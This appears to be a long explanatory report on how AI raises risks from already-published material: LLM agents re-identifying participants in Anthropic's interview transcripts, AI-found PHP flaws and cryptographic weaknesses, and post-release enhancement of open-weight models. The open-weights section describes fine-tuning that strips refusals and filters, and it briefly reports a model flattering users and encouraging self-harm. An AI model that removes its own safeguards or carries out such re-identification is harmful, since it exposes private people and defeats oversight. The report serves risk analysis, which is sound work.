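Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models identified people from Wikipedia pages at high rates but struggled with anonymized court decisions. Models have improved since then, so court decisions may not be safe now. Still, the result suggests that the risk depends on what the publisher removed and how much other information about the people is public.

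### One set of interviews, attacked repeatedly

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for 10 to 15 minutes. The participants were 1,000 people from a broad range of jobs, 125 people from creative professions and 125 scientists. Anthropic removed some details before releasing the transcripts for other researchers to explore.

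The scientists were the most exposed. The interviewer asked them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result, and a description that long can often be matched to the published paper. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to discuss a published work, then had an agent search the web for it. Li confirmed the publication by hand in six cases. Some were theses, which have a single author, while others narrowed the speaker down to one paper's co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

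Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists, choosing those who talked about past research. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of the names to be right. They could check the names only by comparing the transcripts with the scientists' public profiles, so they call the true rate uncertain.

Wen and Li extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and reported 43 verified matches. They counted a match as verified if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, at least twice with high confidence. This filters out lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake in every run, and nobody had a list of the true names to check against. On the first pass, the agent gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts, but in 60 of those cases it had only found the published dataset itself.

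Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53 identifiable transcripts in the same 1,250. They also accepted cases that led to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors.

| Study | Transcripts attacked | Matches | Share | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% | The publication, checked by hand |
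| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | A person, judged by hand |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | The same person in at least three of four runs |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | A person or small group, with supporting evidence |

The counts of 6, 9 and 43 can't establish a growth trend, because Li selected the transcripts most likely to reveal someone's identity, as did Lermen and colleagues, while Wen and Li used every transcript. As percentages, the same results would suggest that attacks were becoming less effective. The difference between 43 and 53 shows how much the definition of a match alone can change the count.

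Li's paper appeared in January 2026, but Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* reports that Li had some positive results within one day of the transcripts' release in December 2025, using a publicly available model. Any belief that the edited transcripts were anonymous was thus already out of date when Anthropic published them. It may have been reasonable a few years earlier, when the same attack would have taken an expert a long time.

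The risk can still grow for interviews that nobody has matched. Li found one scientist whose main project seemed to be under review, and the agent had already found earlier papers by a similar group of authors. Once the paper is published, an attacker may be able to match the interview to the scientist without a better model.

### Anthropic's reply

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that the company take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent in the dataset's notes and had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

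An Anthropic spokesperson told Northeastern University much the same and added that none of the responses were attributed to any individual. The spokesperson said the company follows rigorous procedures for removing identifying information when research participants do expect anonymity.

On this account, Anthropic judged that publishing the transcripts was acceptable because the participants had agreed, and it never judged the transcripts to be anonymous. This is a serious answer, since people are entitled to speak on the record, but the participants may not have known that they were doing so. Li points out that the script for the general workforce included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". A participant could easily take this to mean that nobody would find out who had spoken. The full consent process is not public, so outsiders can't determine what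 the participants understood.

Re-identification matters because some participants said things they would probably not say under their own names. According to Li, some scientists criticised colleagues, some doubted their own technical skills, and some described uses of AI that might break a journal's or an employer's rules. The interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details one at a time, so a participant's answers could identify them together even if no single answer did.

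For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses in line with the choices participants make during the session. This gives participants more say, but they still have to judge how well the de-identification will protect them over time.

### A test with known answers

Nobody could check the matches in the real interviews, so Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, the set of 822 synthetic interviews described earlier. These interviews are based on real people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. Human judges could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones and guessed correctly 49.3% of the time.

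Wen and Li tried 15 combinations of models and settings, and blocked search results from the part of Reddit where they had found the speakers. The five best combinations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the speakers. Two of the five used models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so a company that monitors its own service for such attacks would not see all of them.

With web search switched off, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the speakers, because they had learned public facts about those people in training. A newer model can therefore supply auxiliary data as well as serve as the tool for analysing the text. An organisation that lets people analyse sensitive text only on offline computers has less protection than it may think.

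When the models could search, their main difficulty was finding the right page. If the results included a page naming the speaker, the models identified the speaker 91% of the time, but even the best combination found such a page for only 53% of the interviews. Better search engines and fuller public records would therefore probably raise the success rate even if the models stopped improving.

An attacker could also tell which answers to trust. For six of the combinations, only 18% to 45% of the suggested names were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names that the models rated as high confidence, precision rose to 89% to 97%. This filtering is a crude version of the calibrate stage and takes almost no extra work.

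These rates do not apply to the general public because the sample consists of people who had chosen to present themselves online, including 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 company heads or founders. Professors were the easiest to identify. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the models named 51% of them with high confidence but 6% of the actors, possibly because large casts share the same credits, whereas very few people share a research record. A shop assistant with little online presence would presumably be even harder to identify.

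### What editing the text can achieve

Most publishers of large text collections use software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. Wen and Li tested this masking and several stronger edits on 143 interviews, each of which at least one model had already identified.

| Edit | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0% | 75.1% |
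| Mask names automatically | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that earlier attacks had relied on | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. The masking software looks for names, but most of the clues were in ordinary phrases. The averages make masking look somewhat useful, but they include weak models that a serious attacker would not choose.

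False details misled the models most, but they kept every model from identifying the speaker in only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected that a detail contradicted the rest and discounted it as a transcription error. False details also spoil the data for honest researchers, who can't tell which ones to ignore.

The results on real transcripts are more encouraging. Li and colleagues tested their own method on the 53 identifiable Anthropic interviews. A language model finds the revealing passages, including unusual ones that no standard list would contain, and rewrites them in more general terms. Three different attackers then identified between zero and seven of the speakers, compared with 26 to 40 after ordinary name masking. The rewritten transcripts kept about three-quarters of the information the researchers wanted to preserve.

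A publisher could use this rewriting method today, and it is much better than masking names. But the evidence covers only three attackers from 2026. No later model can recover a detail that the rewriting removed, though one may still identify an interviewee by combining many details that were only made vaguer. The present tests don't show how many of the remaining 46 to 53 interviews rely on this weaker protection.

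### Publishing totals instead of records

Another approach is to publish no individual records. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study how people use its Claude models without reading conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each of about 250,000 conversations per group, and the researchers received only categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic dropped any category with too few users.

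In its appendix to that post, Anthropic describes the attacker it had in mind as a determined outsider with access to the most capable AI models available. A team at Imperial College London with $1,000 in Claude credit spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and identified nobody.

This is stronger evidence than Anthropic offered for the interviews, but it only covers the attackers of August 2026, and the results are now permanently public. Totals can also leak information. In an example from the appendix, a table reports that 70% of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium, and suppresses the rest. Anyone can work out that exactly one conversation showed high frustration.

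The approach makes research harder. When a badly worded question produced misleading categories, the outside groups could not read the conversations to find out why. They had to test their questions on a public collection of chats, and some that worked there failed on conversations with Claude.

### A guarantee that ignores the attacker's ability

With differential privacy, the publisher doesn't need to guess what an attacker can do. The publisher adds random noise to the result, scaled to how much one person's data could change it. Under the definition given earlier, no result is then more than e^ε times as likely with that person's data as without it.

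This limits what anyone can learn about a person from the result. Suppose an attacker wonders whether a certain woman's record is in a clinic's data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the published result equal the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier that result is if her record is there than if it is not. The definition caps that multiplier, so

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before.

If the attacker starts with a 1% suspicion, the odds are 1 to 99. With ε = 1, the multiplier is at most about 2.72, so the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. This limit stays the same even if the attacker has every other patient's record, every public database and a model from 2040. With ε = 10, however, the same 1% suspicion could rise to 99.6%.

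Differential privacy limits only what an attacker can learn from one person's data being included. If the clinic's figures show that nearly all smokers in the town have a certain illness, an attacker can infer that a particular smoker probably has it, even if that smoker was never in the data.

Accretion does not disappear either, but the publisher can track it. When the publisher releases several results from the same data, the total ε is at most the sum of the individual values. Ten statistics with ε = 1 each give a total of at most 10, so a publisher who wants the protection to last has to limit the total and eventually stop answering questions.

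Statistics about large groups lose little accuracy. One person can change a count of patients by at most one, and a standard method with ε = 1 adds noise that averages about one in size. That noise makes no practical difference to a count of 20,000 but makes a count of two useless, as it should, because such a small count reveals a good deal about the two people in it.

A transcript is the extreme case of a small count because it is entirely about one person. To satisfy the definition with a small ε, the published text would have to come out almost the same whichever participant had given the interview, so a researcher could learn hardly anything about that participant from it. Methods for rewriting text with differential privacy avoid this problem by applying the guarantee to each token separately. But Li and colleagues warn that strong noise often damages the coherence of long texts, and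 the version they tested used values of ε from 10 to 140 per token. Over an answer of 100 tokens, even the lowest of those values adds up to 1,000, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of up to e^1000 and so provides no meaningful limit.

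## What happens to published software and encrypted records when attackers get better tools?

Anyone who downloads a program or copies an encrypted message has everything needed to attack it except the knowledge of how. The program may contain a flaw that lets an attacker take over computers running it, and anyone who works out the message's key can read it. Software and encryption, like most anonymized data, are protected by the difficulty of attacking them, but specialists have tested software and encryption much harder, in some cases for decades. AI models are now finding weaknesses that those specialists missed.

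### What a security review certifies

A developer may pay outside experts to search a program for flaws. If they find nothing serious, the review shows only that people with their skills and tools found nothing serious in the time they had. Customers tend to conclude that the program is secure, but any flaw the experts missed is still in every copy.

The best-documented case of 2026 concerns PHP, a programming language used on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. In 2024 the firm Quarkslab did the first external security audit of PHP in years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing one of Quarkslab's findings noticed another problem in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. The security team suspected an attacker could exploit it but found no way to do so. Work on a fix stalled and restarted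 for months because every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party extensions, and the team decided by consensus.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began another audit, under a programme run by OpenAI. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a working attack that let an outsider run commands on a PHP server without a password. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that this fault and a related one had existed for decades. Researchers had found them partly with an OpenAI model. Wiz said that exploiting them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

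A claim that PHP contained no such flaw was always false. In 2024, the security team assumed that attackers had no practical way to use the flaw. That assumption may have been true then and expired by August 2026, when finding a long chain of steps had become much easier.

A review by an AI model has the same limits as one by people. Earlier in 2026 the foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, but it credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the problem was. In November PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), one of them remained because the October fix had been incomplete.

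### A fix also reveals the flaw

A developer repairs a program by publishing a new version. Anyone can compare it with the old one and work out what was wrong. Publication therefore starts a race between attackers, who study the fix, and users, who have to install it.

Security researchers customarily report a flaw privately and give the developer a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. In 2021, Google's Project Zero team adopted a policy of waiting another 30 days to release technical details if the developer met the 90-day deadline, so that users could install the fix. The 90-day period is based on the assumption that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in that time, and the extra 30 days on the assumption that most of them can't reconstruct it from the fix within a few weeks.

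The PHP case weakens the first assumption, because three organisations reported the same fault within two weeks. Calif was working under OpenAI's programme, so the three weren't a random sample, but attackers can use capable models too.

*Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, said anyone can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before, even when the patch comes only in the compiled form that computers run. Google has also described criminals using language models and AI agents to work backwards from security patches, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). These informed observations make it likely that the time between a patch's release and an attack based on it has shrunk,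 but they aren't measurements and don't show how many days or hours remain.

PHP's developers released their fix on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and within the customary 90. They had given it in advance to the companies that package PHP for users, on condition that nobody published early. The secrecy failed in the last two days before the release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how rumours spread online and how Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack. Chainguard, one of the packaging companies, then published the fix more than six hours early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it.

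Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) replied that those reports did not hold up. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did. That may well be true of August, but by mid-October, unless the attempt Amazon recorded was a harmless test, an attacker knew about the flaws before ordinary users did.

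Keeping flaws secret for long is therefore increasingly risky, and the PHP project has changed its rules mainly to avoid causing delays itself. Its security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions, and the foundation says its leadership would now hear much sooner when the repair of a serious flaw is stuck. The team also gave Cloudflare and similar companies time to prepare filters that block the attack before it reaches a website, which protects sites that install the patch late.

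### Finding flaws is faster than installing fixes

As with smart contracts, defenders can use the same models as attackers. The PHP Foundation uses AI to check incoming reports and group those with a common cause, though a person still works on every patch. Since July the team has published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

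A fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. The PHP project publishes source code, other organisations turn it into the packages that servers use, and still others build on those packages. Greig cites an analysis that found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them running versions that no longer receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

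A simple model shows how much installation speed matters. Let u be the share of systems that nobody ever patches, and suppose that half of the remaining unpatched systems get the fix every m days. The share still exposed t days after the fix comes out is

u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/m).

If u is 50%, as Talos estimates, and m is assumed to be 10 days, then 56% of systems are still exposed when attackers take 30 days to turn the fix into an attack, and 97% are when they take one day. Cutting m to one day lowers the 97% to 75%, but faster patching can't lower it below 50%, because half the systems are abandoned. The safety of those systems depends on whether anyone finds the flaw at all, so their owners may be worse off when defenders find and publish it.

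Hurried repairs also cause damage. On the day of the PHP release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Wikipedia suspended some services until it could patch them. In November a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US air traffic system and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after patching that followed the PHP alert. The NSA said only that a classified network had gone down during scheduled maintenance.

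That is the only outage in the series with an official link to AI-found flaws. Microsoft traced its own outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report that the government saw no sign of a connection between the outages. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that mass patching can knock out important systems. An operator who tests a patch for a week may therefore be acting sensibly, although the delay becomes more dangerous as attackers get faster.

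### Recording now to decrypt later

An encrypted message is safe to send over a public network because nobody without the key can read it. But anyone along the route can copy it, and an intelligence agency can store the copy until it finds a way to decrypt it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Deleting the original or changing the key doesn't affect the stored copy, so sending a message is an irrevocable release, even if the sender doesn't think of it as one.

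Governments take seriously the risk that somebody will collect encrypted data today and decrypt it later, because some of it could still do damage in ten years (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Agencies don't publish what they store, so outsiders can't tell how common this practice is.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, have this problem to a lesser degree. A forger has to deceive someone who still accepts the signature, and people can stop accepting a broken scheme. That is why developers have adopted new methods faster for encryption than for signatures, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

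Two developments could make stored encrypted messages readable. One is a large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how such a machine would break RSA, a widely used encryption method, but nobody has built one large enough. The other is a better mathematical method of attack, which might run on existing computers. AI can speed up the search for such a method, and its discovery could come without even the limited warning that engineers' progress towards a quantum computer gives.

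### Which schemes AI weakened in 2026

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) announced several attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. The most serious was on HAWK, a signature scheme entered in a NIST competition. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model took about 60 hours and some $100,000 of computing at list prices to find a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that makes keys easier to recover.

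Most of the other attacks were on shortened ciphers. A cipher such as AES, which protects much of the world's data, scrambles a message by repeating one operation over a number of rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full version has.

| What the AI attacked | What people use | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | Nothing; HAWK was only a candidate | Work to recover a key falls from 2^64 to 2^38 steps |
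| AES-128 with 7 rounds | 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster, but still needs 2^105 chosen messages |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 rounds | 24 rounds | Key recovered in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 with 6 rounds | 32 rounds | A practical attack replaces one that needed over 2^70 message pairs |

None of these results lets anyone read real traffic. The cryptographer JP Aumasson thought that the model's failure to find a stronger attack on AES was perhaps the more significant result. Anthropic described the HAWK attack as cutting the key strength in half, but Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, points out that HAWK-512, a larger version, falls from 128 bits of security to at most 108. Attacking HAWK-512 still takes about a million times less computation than before, and Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that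 HAWK's designers have withdrawn HAWK from the competition.

The harder the model tried, the more its failure can reassure AES users. At first it declined to look for a better attack because it considered one impossible. It found the new method only after an Anthropic researcher repeatedly told it to aim for something worth publishing. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result.

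Less well-known designs have held up worse against AI. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to test published cryptographic constructions and found eight that failed at their stated settings or did not meet their claims, including an electronic voting protocol. In each case, the agents did not break the underlying hard problem but found a fault in how the designers had used it. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, points to a benchmark in which models found a previously unknown way to recover keys from SpoC, an encryption scheme. A recording protected by an obscure scheme is therefore probably at greater risk from AI than one protected by AES.

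### The November result on lattices

NIST has chosen replacements for RSA that should withstand quantum computers. The main ones rely on problems that appear to be very hard to solve in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The standards use lattices with a repeating structure to keep keys small. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased model, that exploits this structure.

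The result concerns the type of lattice underlying three NIST schemes, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA and FN-DSA for signatures, but it breaks none of them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a new panel of cryptographers, estimates that using the result to attack even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still hopelessly impractical.

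The algorithm matters because of how its cost grows. If n is the size of each repeating block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the cost is roughly

n^(c × log2 n),

where c depends on the number of blocks and the details of the method. For large n this grows far more slowly than the exponential cost that cryptographers had expected. The standards use blocks of n = 256 for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which gives 2^(64c), so a cost above 2^1000 means that c is more than 15. If someone found a version with c = 2, the cost would be 2^128, about the level of security that designers often aim for. This rough calculation ignores smaller factors, but it shows why an attack that is useless today can still worry cryptographers. CIRG expects improvements soon and leaves open whether they will ever threaten the standards.

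Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice scheme, and its other three papers support the security of lattice encryption. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. It describes these attacks as only slightly faster than exponential.

Meanwhile, rumours had spread that an AI company had broken RSA. Martin calls those claims false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose blog had fed the speculation, wrote on 30 November that he had no firm information about any immediate threat, only untraceable rumours that he could not entirely rule out. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, quotes the post.

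### A repair can't reach a recording

Owners of old copies of a program can remove a flaw by installing a patch, but a new encryption scheme protects only messages sent after the switch. Suppose a website replaces its scheme in 2030 and someone breaks the old one in 2036. Traffic recorded before 2030 then becomes readable, and the website can't re-encrypt copies it doesn't hold. A patch can't recover data that attackers have already stolen, but if the owner installs it before anyone exploits the flaw, it prevents the harm completely.

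Keeping an attack secret also achieves less for encryption. Anthropic showed its lattice results to several of the panel's members two weeks before publication. If the attack had been practical, such a delay could have given operators time to protect new traffic, but for traffic already recorded it would only have postponed when others learned the method.

Ryan nevertheless advises operators who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a hurried change of keys is more likely to expose data than the new algorithm is. CIRG recommends continuing the move away from RSA and similar methods, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

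About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network already uses ML-KEM, typically combined with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. This combination protects well against a new attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers. It adds little against a quantum computer, which would break the older method and leave recorded traffic protected only by ML-KEM. CIRG therefore encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, though this can protect a message only if the sender does it before sending.

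## Can open model weights become more dangerous after release?

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its answers. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. The published weights stay the same, but other people work out how to get more capability from them.

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, which AI researchers call elicitation. They prompt it in different ways, give it tools such as a web browser, let it work for longer or train it a little more. A low score shows only that these methods failed to bring out an ability. The weights may still contain it, and somebody may later find a method that brings it out.

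A developer that keeps its weights private can correct a mistake after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot take back copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Anyone with a copy can also switch off the filters that come with it, and no company sees what they ask.

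### Five ways to improve a finished model

A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a model after its initial training, for a small fraction of the cost of that training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed the enhancements of the time and sorted them into tools, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work, such as by turning it into an agent), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training.

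Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten on a general-knowledge test, so Davidson and colleagues converted every improvement into training compute, the number of operations a computer performs to train a model. If an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with compute C, and developers would need compute C′ to reach the same score by ordinary training alone, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

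For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The table gives one example of each type.

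| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding: an agent called LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
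| Choosing answers: a second model rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data: training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. The further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that went into GPT-4. At that price, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Many more people could therefore afford to enhance a leading model than to build one.

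Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any one of these estimates. They could not tell how large the combined gain from several enhancements is, or whether gains grow or shrink as models get bigger. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

### What later measurements found

The most important enhancement since that survey has been reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced it with its o1 model in September 2024. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain at about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. The training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, which would mean roughly a threefold gain from each.

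The estimate relies partly on guesses about which older model each reasoning model was built on. The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains came in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback, so reasoning training may help less there.

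Enhancements have also come to require more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, developers once used about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for everything after it. Around September 2024, they learned to use much more compute effectively in the later stage. The figure of under 1% therefore describes the methods of 2023. An attacker can still improve a model with little compute, but may not have enough for the best improvement available.

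Tools can add a great deal when they supply information that the weights lack, as web search did in Wen and Li's test.

The evidence on agent software is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in one agent program and 55.4% in another. It also cites a difference of up to 15 points for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, an older model.

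However, most such comparisons used only one run of each combination. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that the same model in the same program can vary by up to six points between runs. They ran seven models in three widely used agent programs and repeated the runs unchanged. Where they had enough tasks to bound the difference between two programs, it was at most 2 to 5 points. Switching programs changed about as many results as running the same one again. But one program trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

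*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three agent programs and found that the program explained 0.3% of the variance in results, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Liu and Han also cite a study in which 35 successive versions of one program did not significantly improve the results of a fixed model. This is the most relevant of these findings to what happens after a release.

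All these studies compare finished agent programs with one another, so they don't measure how much a model gains from agent software compared with having none. That gain is probably large, but a tester who uses one good program on release day probably measures most of it. This is less certain for older models, given the wide range of scores for GPT-4o.

### Llama 3.1 and the thousand examples

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared. By early 2025, some people who worried about open weights were citing it as a warning, arguing that anyone could now turn it into a reasoning model very cheaply by training it on 1,000 worked solutions, which had not been possible when Meta released it.

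The 1,000 solutions come from Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions, used a Google model to generate reasoning for each, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training a model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to correct a mistake.

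Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is much smaller than Llama. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its score rose from 8 to 15 after the training and to 17 with the longer thinking. The original model did worse than the trained one even with more computation, when the researchers let it try each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the later s1.1 models were also Qwen models.

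*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the weights. Only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, which supports this reading because it means the model probably learned a way of working rather than new facts. But experiments on one family of models can't show that another would respond as readily.

Other teams did turn Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model, at far greater cost. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 5 million examples, which took 71,616 processor-hours. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as s1 needed, and the chips were newer. At an assumed $5 an hour, the training would cost about $360,000, compared with $35 for s1. Even so, it used 56 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train the original model.

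| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before s1 | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| The same model after s1, with longer thinking | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning switched off | 11.4% | 39.4% |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning switched on | 81.9% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, version of May 2025 | 86.5% | 78.1% |

The scores with reasoning switched off are for the retrained model, so they don't show how the original Llama would do. *Llama-Nemotron* (NVIDIA, 2025) offers a better comparison. NVIDIA cut Llama 3.1 405B down to 253 billion parameters and trained it further. The resulting model scored 76.0% on the science questions, compared with 43.4% for the original. NVIDIA also found that programming ability kept rising as it increased the examples from 25,000 to 736,000. A thousand examples may therefore produce large gains in mathematics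 but not in programming, which matters more to someone planning a cyberattack.

The retraining also weakened Llama's refusals. Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually refuse, and scored each model on them, with a higher score mostly meaning fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored 57.1, and the original Llama scored 21.7.

Llama's weights thus became much more capable within about a year of their release, through methods that became public only after the release. But both teams trained partly on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025. Anyone able to repeat their work could have downloaded R1 instead, and its May 2025 version scored higher than Hermes 4 on both tests.

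### OpenAI's search for the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests, although an attacker can train the refusals away.

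Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the means to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The study covers biology and cybersecurity. It leaves out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from a high level there and unlikely to get much closer with a little more training.

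The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did not make it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. In one exercise, it had to find errors that another model, o3, had planted in laboratory protocols.

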